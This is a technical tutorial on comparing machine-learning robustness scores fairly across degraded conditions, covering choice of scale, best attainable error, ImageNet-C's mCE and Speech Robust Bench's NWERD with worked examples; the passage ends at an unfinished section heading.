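# Comparing robustness results fairly when degraded conditions make the task harder

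## Why error rates from different conditions are hard to compare

A robustness benchmark tests a machine-learning system on ordinary inputs and again on inputs that someone has deliberately made worse. For example, an image classifier might label a set of clean photographs, then the same photographs with noise, blur or fog added. Each setting in which systems take the test is a *condition*, and the change that makes the inputs worse is a *degradation*. Results are usually reported as an *error rate*, the share of items a system gets wrong, or as accuracy, the share it gets right. Error rates nearly always rise under degradation, but the rise is hard to interpret because the system may be fragile, the degraded inputs may be too hard for any system, or both.

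Most benchmarks also vary the strength of a degradation, called its *severity*. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, built the image benchmark ImageNet-C from 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels each, for a total of 75 degraded conditions. A severity level sets how strongly the input changes, which may not match *difficulty*, or how hard a condition makes the task for systems in general. They noted that fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and they adjusted for such differences by dividing each system's errors by those of a reference model. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, use a severity scale from 0 to 1 for every fault, but a severity of 1 means random noise of one standard deviation in one scenario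 and a spike of 7.5 standard deviations in another. They chose these endpoints as common stress levels, and the two may not be equally hard to forecast through.

Some benchmarks instead set severity levels by how well people do the task. For *CHAOS*, a test of how well AI models read charts, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 42 participants charts at ten strengths of each visual degradation, starting from the strongest. The "easy" level is the highest at which at least 90% of participants had read the chart correctly, and the "hard" level is the highest at which at least one person had. For warped charts, these were levels 3 and 9. The labels therefore describe difficulty for people, and a chart that one participant in 42 can read may challenge a model differently.

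### Three questions in one table

Suppose System A gets 5% of clean images wrong and 15% of the same images wrong under heavy noise, while System B gets 20% and 40% wrong. Leaving sampling error aside, a reader can ask three questions about these error rates.

Systems A and B both make more errors under noise, so noise is the harder condition for these two. It is unclear how much harder, because the error rate rises by 10 points for A and 20 for B, and it might barely rise for a system trained on noisy images. One system's results therefore cannot establish how hard a condition is for systems in general.

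System A is better than system B in both conditions. Each of these is a *within-condition comparison*, in which A and B face the same images with the same noise, so whatever makes those images hard affects both systems. The unit of measurement doesn't matter, because any rescaling that keeps error rates in the same order leaves A ahead.

When people ask which system is more robust, they generally mean which one's performance drops least in degraded conditions, and the table does not show this. For each forecasting model, Windmann and colleagues separately report the error on clean data, the error in the worst fault scenario, and the degradation between clean and faulty data, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

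### Four measures of the same loss

At least four common measures describe how much A and B lost. The *absolute drop* is clean accuracy minus degraded accuracy, in percentage points. *Retention* is degraded accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The *error ratio* is degraded error divided by clean error. The *log-odds drop* is clean log-odds minus degraded log-odds, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A's log-odds fall by 1.21, from ln(95/5) = 2.94 in clean conditions to ln(85/15) = 1.73 in noise.

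| Measure | System A | System B | Which loses less | B's error under noise, had it lost as much as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 20 points | A | 30% |
| Retention | 0.89 | 0.75 | A | 28% |
| Error ratio | 3 | 2 | B | 60% |
| Change in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.98 | B | 46% |

Each measure implies how a loss observed in one system should carry over to a system with a different clean error rate, and the last column shows these predictions for B. B's actual error of 40% is worse than the first two measures predict from A's result and better than the other two predict. The error ratio can also predict impossible values. For example, a system with 40% clean error and A's threefold rise would get 120% of its answers wrong.

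The same disagreement arises in epidemiology when researchers ask whether one exposure makes another more harmful. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer risks from a study of smoking and asbestos. Risk was higher with asbestos exposure than without it, at 0.67% against 0.11% among non-smokers and 4.50% against 0.95% among smokers. The absolute increase is far larger for smokers, but the risk ratio is larger for non-smokers, about 6.1 against 4.7. VanderWeele and Knol also state that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. So if two systems in a benchmark differ in clean accuracy but have the same drop in accuracy under degraded conditions, their error ratios must differ.

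Their tutorial gives a practical reason to prefer absolute differences for some decisions, which is that they show how many cases are affected. Someone about to run A or B on 1,000 images can expect noise to cause 100 additional mistakes with A and 200 with B, and the error ratio doesn't matter for that decision. This is a good argument for using absolute differences when the number of mistakes matters, but it doesn't show that B's internal processing is more sensitive to noise than A's.

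Published benchmarks use different measures. *reWordBench* (2025), which rewrites the inputs of reward models (models that score other models' answers), reports the absolute drop in accuracy. *TS-Fault* (2026) ranks 21 forecasting models by their median relative degradation under faults, and finds that the most accurate models on clean data tend to rank low, with a rank correlation of −0.54. The model iTransformer falls from third place on clean data to last in robustness. Some of that reversal may come from the measure. Relative degradation is calculated by dividing by the clean error, so a modest absolute rise in error becomes a large relative rise for a very accurate model, as with A's factor of three. Ranking by mean error under faults instead puts the large pretrained models at the bottom, because a few extreme cases inflate their means.

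Moured and colleagues combined relative and absolute loss in a single robustness score, arguing that earlier measures neglect clean performance. Their formula gives A 0.92 and B 0.78. It gives 0.85 to a system that is right 60% of the time with or without noise, so that system scores below A even though A lost 10 points and it lost none. The score therefore rises with accuracy as well as steadiness, and combining the two scales is still a choice of scale.

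### Why arithmetic alone cannot pick the scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated this problem with an imagined memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two study conditions. Recall falls further in one study condition than in the other, but this doesn't establish that people forget faster there. Psychologists care about the probability of recall only as a sign of something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information, and they usually know only that better information gives better recall. Loftus drew four curves that could link quality to probability, all consistent with the same data. The difference in forgetting remained under two of the curves, disappeared under another, and reversed under the fourth.

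The same can happen to A and B. Suppose that each system extracts evidence from an image, that the evidence is normally distributed, and that the system succeeds when the evidence passes a threshold. Loftus used a similar assumption from signal-detection theory as one of his examples. When the accuracies are converted into standard deviations along the normal curve, A falls from 1.64 to 1.04 and B from 0.84 to 0.25, losses of 0.61 and 0.59. On this scale the two systems are about equally robust, although the data are unchanged.

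Loftus's rule is that a difference in loss is sure to survive rescaling only when the lines cross. If noise had raised A's error to 45% and left B's at 40%, A would have done better on clean images and B on noisy ones, and A would have lost more on any scale that preserves order. The actual figures do not cross, so they form what *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls a *removable* pattern, one that a suitable change of scale makes vanish. In the paper's example, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h over 100 kilometres saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14, so equal gains in speed save unequal amounts of time. The paper's survey suggests that researchers seldom consider this. Only four of 100 psychology students, staff and other respondents recognised a removable interaction, and of 66 significant interactions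 in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four clearly crossed.

One could avoid scales by looking only at order. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) does so with a rank difference, which compares a model's rank under noise with its rank on clean images. If two models swap ranks, that is a crossing, and rescaling cannot account for it. But the measure captures only changes in order. A stays ahead of B throughout, so neither changes rank, and the rank difference can't show which lost less. When many models are compared, the number of places a model moves also depends on how close the other models' scores are to its own.

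A theory of how the degradation causes errors could justify a choice of scale. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued this for medicine in 1958, and Huitfeldt (2022) sets out her reasoning in *Mindel C. Sheps*. For a harmful exposure such as smoking, Sheps measured the share of people who would have survived without the exposure but are killed by it. The benchmark equivalent is the share of images that a system gets right when they are clean but wrong when they are noisy. One minus retention puts this share at 10.5% for A and 25% for B, but only if noise never turns a wrong answer into a right one. If noise made A lose 13 points of correct answers and gain 3, its accuracy would still drop by 10 points, but the share spoiled would be 13.7%. Comparing clean and noisy results item by item reveals these gains and losses, while averages show only the net drop.

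Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that the survivors' ratio stays the same across groups with different starting risks when one kind of susceptibility produces the whole effect and occurs independently of the starting risk. They call these strong assumptions. Noise would meet them if it made a random tenth of the items unanswerable and left no chance of a lucky guess, and every system would then have a retention of 0.90. A is close to that at 0.89, but B, at 0.75, has lost much more than such noise would explain. But noise might instead weaken the evidence in every image a little, in which case the normal curve is the better guide and A and B come out level. The four error rates fit both accounts, so telling them apart would require more evidence, such as results at several severities or records of which images failed.

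### When one condition is a sharper test

Even after a scale is chosen, a weak system can seem especially sensitive to noise merely because the noisy condition separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman met this problem in research on schizophrenia. As Chapman and Chapman (1984) recall in *This Week's Citation Classic*, patients did worse than other people on almost every task, so investigators looked for tasks where the deficit was unusually large. The Chapmans came to suspect that many of the findings were artefacts. A group that is weaker overall falls furthest behind on the tests with the highest reliability and the widest spread of scores, which tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* defines discriminating power, the property that differs between these tests,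 as a test's ability to register true differences between individuals.

Suppose a weak system trails a strong one by exactly one unit of log-odds in every condition. On easy clean images, the strong system is right 98% of the time and the weak one 94.7%, a gap of 3.3 points. If noise then lowers both systems' log-odds by the same amount, so that the strong system falls to 62.2%, the weak one falls to 37.8%, and the gap grows to over 24 points. A table of accuracies would make the weak system seem much less robust to noise, even though noise reduced both systems' log-odds equally.

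The same reasoning favours B when we compare it with A. B trails A by 1.56 units of log-odds on clean images. If it had trailed by as much under noise, it would have got 46% wrong instead of 40%. So B's larger drop in accuracy isn't evidence that it is especially weak to noise, if we again assume that log-odds is the scale on which general ability stays constant.

In 1973, Chapman and Chapman advised researchers to match tasks on reliability and on the average and spread of item difficulty before comparing deficits, using only healthy people as the standard. A benchmark could do something similar by selecting clean and noisy items on which a set of reference systems scores alike. However, it would have to discard many of the easiest clean items and the hardest noisy ones, and so would miss some of the effect of the degradation. It can also help to know that the artefact makes deficits look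 larger on more discriminating tests. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of first-episode schizophrenia, found a deficit specific to one task. True differences between people produced a variance of 2.74 on the critical trials of that task and 15.76 on the comparison task. The larger deficit therefore appeared on the less discriminating test, the opposite of what the artefact predicts.

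### The best attainable error

Under heavy degradation, a perfect score is often impossible, which none of the measures so far take into account. If noise has removed everything that distinguished a cat from a dog, no system can do better than guess. The lowest error rate that any system could reach with the information left in the input is the *best attainable error*, which statisticians call the Bayes error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) describes using it to separate a deficiency of the current model from the inherent difficulty of the task.

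With two classes, let *p* be the probability, given everything in the image, that the right label is "cat". The best possible answer is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The best attainable error is the average of this probability over all images.

Suppose every clean image in a set of cat and dog pictures clearly shows which animal it is, so the lowest possible error is zero. Noise then erases the label information in 30% of the images and leaves the rest legible. If cats and dogs are equally common among the erased images, even the best guess is wrong half the time, so no system can average below 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.15, or 15% error, under noise, though lucky guesses may bring it lower on a particular test set. A system with 4% error on clean images and 18% under noise is therefore 4 points above the limit on clean images and 3 points above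 it under noise, and most of the 14-point rise in its error comes from the lost label information.

The system has not necessarily become better at using the information that remains. Those 3 points of avoidable error all fall on the 70% of images that are still legible, so its error rate on those images is 4.3%, about the same as the 4% on clean images. The limit also depends on the balance of classes. If nine in ten of the erased images show cats, a system that always answers "cat" is wrong on a tenth of them, and the limit falls from 15% to 3%.

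Knowing the lowest attainable error in each condition can change which of A and B appears more robust. Suppose the lowest attainable error is zero on clean images and 10% under noise. A's avoidable error is then 5 points in both conditions, while B's rises from 20 points to 30. The ratio of noisy to clean avoidable error is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so A appears more robust by this measure, although it appeared less robust when the ratio was calculated from total error.

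On real data nobody knows *p*, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses the common method of asking many people to label each image and treating the share who say "cat" as *p*. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, this method gives a best attainable error higher than the error of an existing neural network, which is impossible. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to a difference in labelling. The original labels were based on the images before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but the 47 to 63 people who later labelled each test image saw only the shrunken version, so their doubts reflected how hard the small images are for people.

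Even *calibrated* probabilities, where events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, can give the wrong limit. If half the images are of cats, a forecaster who answers "50% cat" for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the formula would give a limit of 50% even if every image were unambiguous. Ushio and colleagues prove that, for two-class problems, a correction called isotonic calibration leads to the right value as data accumulate, provided that the raw probabilities rank the images correctly.

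### Floors, ceilings and guessing

Error rates are also hard to compare near the ends of the scale. Near the ceiling, two systems that make almost no errors on clean data look equal even if one is better. If noise then separates them, that existing difference in ability can be mistaken for a difference in robustness. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against basing a claim on such a condition, since tests at chance or at ceiling have little power to detect small differences. Near the floor, a system can appear robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. In a two-choice task guessing yields 50%, so a system with 55% accuracy on clean images can lose only about 5 points before it is guessing. If noise reduces its accuracy to 50%, its absolute drop is 5 points, its retention 0.91, its error ratio 1.1 and its change in log-odds 0.20. It looks more robust than A on all four measures, even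 though A still gets 85% of the noisy images right. A chance-corrected score, which counts guessing as zero, shows that the system has lost all of its above-chance accuracy.

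## ImageNet-C: dividing by a reference model's errors

ImageNet-C adjusts for difficulty by counting the errors an existing model makes on the same corrupted images, since the best attainable error on them is unknown. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Some corruptions vary at random, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. They discouraged training on the 15 types and supplied four others, such as speckle noise, for tuning models.

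ImageNet-C's reference model is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The benchmark divides a model's error rates by AlexNet's to make them more comparable before averaging them. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations," which introduced ImageNet-C, says that any baseline would do, even one with 100% error on everything, which would leave a plain average of error rates.

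### The formulas

Let E(f, s, c) be the error rate of model f on corruption type c at severity s, meaning the percentage of images for which the model's first guess is wrong. The sign Σ means adding up over the five severities. The *corruption error* of model f on corruption c is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) ÷ Σ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of CE(f, c) over the 15 corruption types. Lower is better. Most papers express mCE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. A model that got every image wrong would score about 129, because AlexNet gets some of them right.

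The metric sums the errors of the evaluated model and the reference model over all five severities before dividing. One extra point of error therefore counts the same at severity 1 as at severity 5, and the division adjusts only for differences between corruption types.

*Relative mCE* looks at how much the error rises. If E(f, clean) is the model's error on the original images, then

Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] ÷ Σ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

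and relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 types. The formula in the 2019 paper leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) adds the brackets that make it every severity, and the published scores fit only that reading. ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, has an error of 23.9% on clean images and about 54.9% under elastic distortion, a rise of 31 points. AlexNet's rise is 21.1 points. Dividing the first by the second gives 147%, and the published figure is 146%.

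### How much each corruption counts

The table gives AlexNet's published error on each corruption, averaged over the five severities, and how far that error rises above AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%. The two weight columns show how much one point of error on that corruption counts compared with one point on impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour). The ResNet-50 errors are approximate, calculated from its published corruption errors.

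| Corruption | AlexNet error | Rise above clean | Weight in mCE | Weight in relative mCE | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 45.1 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 45.9 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 48.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 38.5 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 39.1 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 74% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 35.1 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 61% |
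| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 36.3 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 43.2 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 39.2 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 38.4 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 13.0 | 1.63 | 3.75 | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 41.8 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 61% |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 21.1 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 28.3 | 1.29 | 1.72 | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 17.2 | 1.52 | 2.84 | 47% |

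One point of brightness error adds 1/56.5, or 1.77 points, to the brightness score. One point of impulse-noise error adds 1/92.3, or 1.08 points, to the noise score, so a point of brightness error counts 1.63 times as much. Suppose two models make the same errors except that one makes five extra mistakes per 100 brightened images and the other makes eight extra per 100 images with impulse noise. The second model gets a slightly better mCE, although it makes more mistakes.

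Relative mCE makes the weights more unequal, because subtracting AlexNet's clean error of 43.5 from both denominators leaves 13.0 for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise. A point of brightness error therefore counts 3.75 times as much as a point of impulse noise error. A single corruption can also change the average substantially. SqueezeNet, a small network with almost the same clean error as AlexNet, has a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG compression. Its relative mCE is 117.9, but would be about 110 if JPEG compression were excluded.

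It's unclear what these weights should represent. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. A plain average of error rates would estimate this if all 75 conditions were equally common. AlexNet's errors don't measure how common fog or JPEG compression is, so someone choosing a model for a foggy port would do better to weight each corruption by how often they expect it to occur.

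### How mCE improved while relative mCE did not

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed", and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images. Effective robustness, a later measure, builds on a similar idea.

Both results follow from the same error rates. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79%, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50's error on corrupted images is about 18 points lower than AlexNet's, so its mCE is lower. But ResNet-50's error rises by about 37 points and AlexNet's by only about 35, so ResNet-50's relative mCE is higher.

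Whether this means robustness stood still depends on the scale. Relative mCE compares absolute drops, and some other common measures give different results. ResNet-50 does better on retention, keeping 51% of its clean accuracy under corruption while AlexNet keeps 37%. AlexNet does better on the error ratio, at 1.81 against 2.55. The drop in log-odds is almost the same for both, 1.58 for AlexNet and 1.60 for ResNet-50. AlexNet's accuracy also had less room to fall, since it was only 56.5% on clean images.

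Other networks in the same paper did better than ResNet-50 on both scores. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4, and a lower relative mCE, at 92.8. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't fully determine either score.

The two scores still diverge in newer work such as *From Code to Field* (2025), which tests networks that diagnose disease from photographs of mango leaves, with ResNet-101 as the reference. Xception has a lower mCE than the ResNets, but its relative corruption errors exceed 130 for several kinds of noise. A grower who wants the fewest wrong diagnoses can compare the error rates behind the mCE, while an engineer studying how noise affects Xception needs the relative corruption errors.

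### What changes with another reference

Dividing by the reference model's error doesn't change the ranking within one corruption, because every model's error is divided by the same number. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points this out for its own ResNet-18 reference. The division matters only when someone averages over corruptions.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes mCE depend on AlexNet's own strengths and weaknesses. AlexNet makes more errors under altered contrast (85.3%) than under glass blur (82.6%), while ResNet-50 makes fewer under altered contrast (about 61%) than under glass blur (about 74%). Neither network's errors purely measure how hard the corruptions are for systems in general. If AlexNet is unusually poor at handling altered contrast, mCE gives contrast errors too little weight in every later model's score.

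Changing the reference model can even reverse which system ranks better on average. Suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions, brightness and impulse noise, and compares two new systems, C and D. The table uses the errors of AlexNet and ResNet-50 given above.

| | Brightness error | Impulse-noise error | Average score with AlexNet as reference | Average score with ResNet-50 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
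| System C | 20% | 70% | 56 | 77 |
| System D | 30% | 50% | 54 | 79 |

The choice of baseline affects the ranking, since D wins with AlexNet as the reference and C wins with ResNet-50. A point of brightness error weighs about 1.6 times as much as a point of noise error with AlexNet, but about 2.4 times as much with ResNet-50, which is enough for C's ten-point lead on brightness to outweigh D's twenty-point lead on noise.

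Such reversals happen only when each model does better than the other on some corruptions. The main comparison in the 2019 paper covers seven networks, and they keep their order if ResNet-50 replaces AlexNet as the reference, because the better networks are better on most corruptions. But a model can improve on some corruptions while getting worse on others, especially when researchers train it against one kind. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a network with random noise added to its images. In one case, average error over 19 corruptions fell from 51.3% to 46.3%, but over the 15 corruptions that were not noise it rose from 46.2% to 46.4%. Whether the training appears to help, and by how much, therefore depends on the weight given to noise.

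*How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarising computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for normalised results. For two scores, this is the square root of their product. Changing the reference multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the order stays the same. C's geometric mean is √(20 × 70) = 37.4 and D's is √(30 × 50) = 38.7, so C ranks ahead whatever the reference. However, D has the lower plain average error, 40% against 45%, and would make fewer mistakes if the two corruptions were equally common. Using the geometric mean is therefore still a choice about how to trade one corruption against another. It also doesn't work for relative scores, which can be negative.

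Relative scores can also become very large when the reference model hardly degrades, because the denominator is then small. Suppose a corruption raises the reference's error by half a percentage point and a new system's error by three. The new system's relative corruption error is 600, which alone would add 40 points to an average over 15 corruptions. Small denominators are more likely when the reference is more accurate and robust.

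*RECAP* (2026), which proposes an image classifier of the same name, uses AlexNet as the reference on a task where AlexNet's clean error is only 2.1%. The paper notes that relative corruption errors can fall below zero when a system does slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. The RECAP classifier has the lowest relative mCE in the comparison, 34.1, but its clean error is higher. The low score shows that its error rises less than AlexNet's, but a system that got every image wrong in every condition would score even better, at zero, so relative mCE needs to be read alongside clean error.

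### Different calculations under the name mCE

Many papers use the name mCE for a plain average error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) explicitly departs from the original by omitting the division by AlexNet's errors for both mCE and relative mCE. Siedel and colleagues use the 100% baseline that Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed, over 19 corruption types. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines mCE as 100 minus mean accuracy and warns in a footnote that its values are not directly comparable to normalised ones.

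ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 by the original formula and about 61 as a plain average, so a reader who compared the two figures would see a 16-point improvement in an unchanged network. The same switch lowers its relative mCE from 105 to 37.

*Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), which compares newer architectures, does not divide by AlexNet's errors and uses only severities 2 and 5. Its text describes adding the two errors, but its printed formula subtracts one from the other. Papers that do divide by AlexNet's errors may still differ in detail. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that papers use slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it takes its AlexNet errors from another paper. It reports both the plain average and the normalised score, so readers can compare its results with papers that use either measure.

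### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, the best network named above, ResNeXt-50, had an mCE of 68.2, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues reached 22.0 by letting a model adapt to the unlabelled corrupted images during testing, which a fixed model cannot do. They described this as approaching their baseline's clean error of 11.6%, but the two numbers are in different units. An mCE of 22.0 means the model makes 22% as many errors as AlexNet, or gets roughly 17% of images wrong.

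*DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 without such adaptation, for a vision model of the same name with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's fixed image features. The classifier's clean error is 11.6%, and its mCE implies an error of roughly 15% on corrupted images. This is a rise of about 4 points, compared with 35 for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. By this estimate, DINOv3 loses less than either model on all four measures (absolute drop, retention, error ratio and log-odds), so the claim that robustness has barely changed since AlexNet no longer holds for this benchmark.

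Clean accuracy also predicts mCE poorly among these models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PE | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |

SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is half as high again.

Low scores may partly reflect the models' training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that huge collections of web images already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how models trained on them handle new distortions. They built a replacement with six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted stickers. The scores of the 58 models they tested level off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but still vary widely on LAION-C.

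Lower accuracy on LAION-C could mean that its distortions are less familiar to models or that they destroy more information. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one model further on distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in stickers. Much of the original loss therefore came from the model and not from missing information. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining error on the sticker-covered images any system could avoid.

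Other tests show more fragility than the best mCE scores suggest. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, including compression and brightness changes. They measured how the edits changed each model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image, and found that the models were generally not robust. An embedding can shift without changing the label, so keeping embeddings stable is a different requirement from low classification error, but the edits also reduced accuracy in applications built on the embeddings.

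Researchers still use mCE, often with a new reference model. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN. Its scores range from 0.75 for ConvNeXt to 1.85 for MnasNet, even though MnasNet's accuracy on clean images is above 97%. *BayesQ* (2025), which compresses networks by storing their numbers less precisely, divides by the errors of the uncompressed model, so a score of 1 means compression did no net harm under corruption.

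*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images and uses the least accurate model on each dataset as the reference. The reference is right 85.3% of the time on one dataset and 31.2% on the other, so mCE values from the two datasets are hard to compare. Windmann and colleagues use mCE to compare models with the reference and use other measures for the worst condition.

Other papers report plain accuracy instead of mCE. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy for each of the 15 corruptions and their average, with no reference model. *Later Is Better* (2026), which is about making vision models faster, reports accuracy on two successors to ImageNet-C, using only severity 5 and a standard subset of 5,000 images. One of these successors uses 3D geometry to make the corruptions more realistic, according to *A Survey on the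 Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023). *SwordBench* (2026) instead leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. AlexNet's published errors are averages over all five severities, so they cannot serve as the denominator for results at severity 5 alone.

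## Speech Robust Bench: dividing by the measured loss of signal quality

Dividing by AlexNet's errors ties a benchmark to AlexNet's strengths and weaknesses. For speech recognition, *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how badly each degradation damages the signal, without using a reference model's results on the task. Like mCE, its score divides errors by a measure of difficulty before averaging, but the divisor is an estimate of how bad the recording sounds.

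### From word errors to NWERD

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its *word error rate* (WER), the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that would turn the system's transcript into the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn lights of now", the system has dropped one word, got one wrong and added one, so its WER is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A system that adds many words can have a WER above 100%. WER also counts every error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning, a limitation that *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

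*WER degradation*, or WERD, is the absolute increase in WER from clean speech to a degraded scenario. For artificial degradations such as added noise, both error rates come from the same sentences. For real accents and conversations, Shah and colleagues subtract the error rate on a separate set of clean audiobook recordings, so the difference also includes any effect of different speakers, vocabulary and speaking styles.

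The *normalised* form, NWERD, divides this rise by the estimated loss of quality, D:

NWERD = 100 × WERD ÷ D

The paper's description omits the factor of 100, but the published scores imply it. A D of 50 therefore doubles the rise in errors, and a D of 100 leaves it unchanged.

Shah and colleagues calculated D using two programs that predict the average rating human listeners would give a recording. DNSMOS is a neural network that uses only the degraded recording, while PESQ uses signal processing to compare the degraded recording with the clean one. The researchers multiplied the predicted ratings by −1, so that higher numbers mean worse sound, and rescaled them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Where both programs apply, D is roughly the average of the two results.

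As with mCE, the division can change rankings only when someone averages over scenarios. An extra error then counts more in scenarios where D is low.

### The scenarios and the English results

The benchmark has 114 scenarios, many of which apply one type of degradation at one of four severities. Shah and colleagues added background noise and echoes to clean speech, and applied effects such as pitch and speed changes. They also included computer-generated speech, real recordings of people with accents, and recordings of real meetings and dinner parties. The meetings and parties had one set of microphones close to the speakers and another across the room.

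The table gives NWERD for two of the recognisers they tested, OpenAI's Whisper large and NVIDIA's Canary. Lower is better.

| Category | Whisper, English | Canary, English | Whisper, Spanish | Canary, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accents | 11.2 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 699.9 |
| Audio processing | 12.7 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Environmental noise | 3.1 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| White noise | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
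| Special effects | 2.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 30.5 |
| Gatherings, distant microphone | 40.9 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Gatherings, close microphone | 34.9 | 36.7 | – | – |
| Echo and room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 36.3 |
| Computer-generated speech | 4.4 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| Average | 13.0 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 120.3 |

In English, Whisper has the best average of the models tested. Canary comes fifth, although it ranked first on the public Open ASR Leaderboard, where Whisper large ranked tenth. More than half of the gap between their averages comes from special effects and room acoustics. Canary is especially sensitive to echo and to changes in speed and pitch.

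Whisper's lead over Canary does not depend on the divisor. Whisper scores lower in eight of the nine English categories, so almost any set of weights would put it ahead. Averaging the paper's unnormalised figures the same way gives a rise of about 9.3 points for Whisper and 12.7 for Canary.

But a recogniser whose WER rises more can still make fewer errors. On audiobook recordings with environmental noise, Whisper's WER rises by 2.0 points, from 3.9% to 5.9%, while Canary's rises by 3.0 points, from 1.7% to 4.7%. Canary makes fewer errors on those recordings, even though its robustness score in that category is worse.

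### The arbitrary zero

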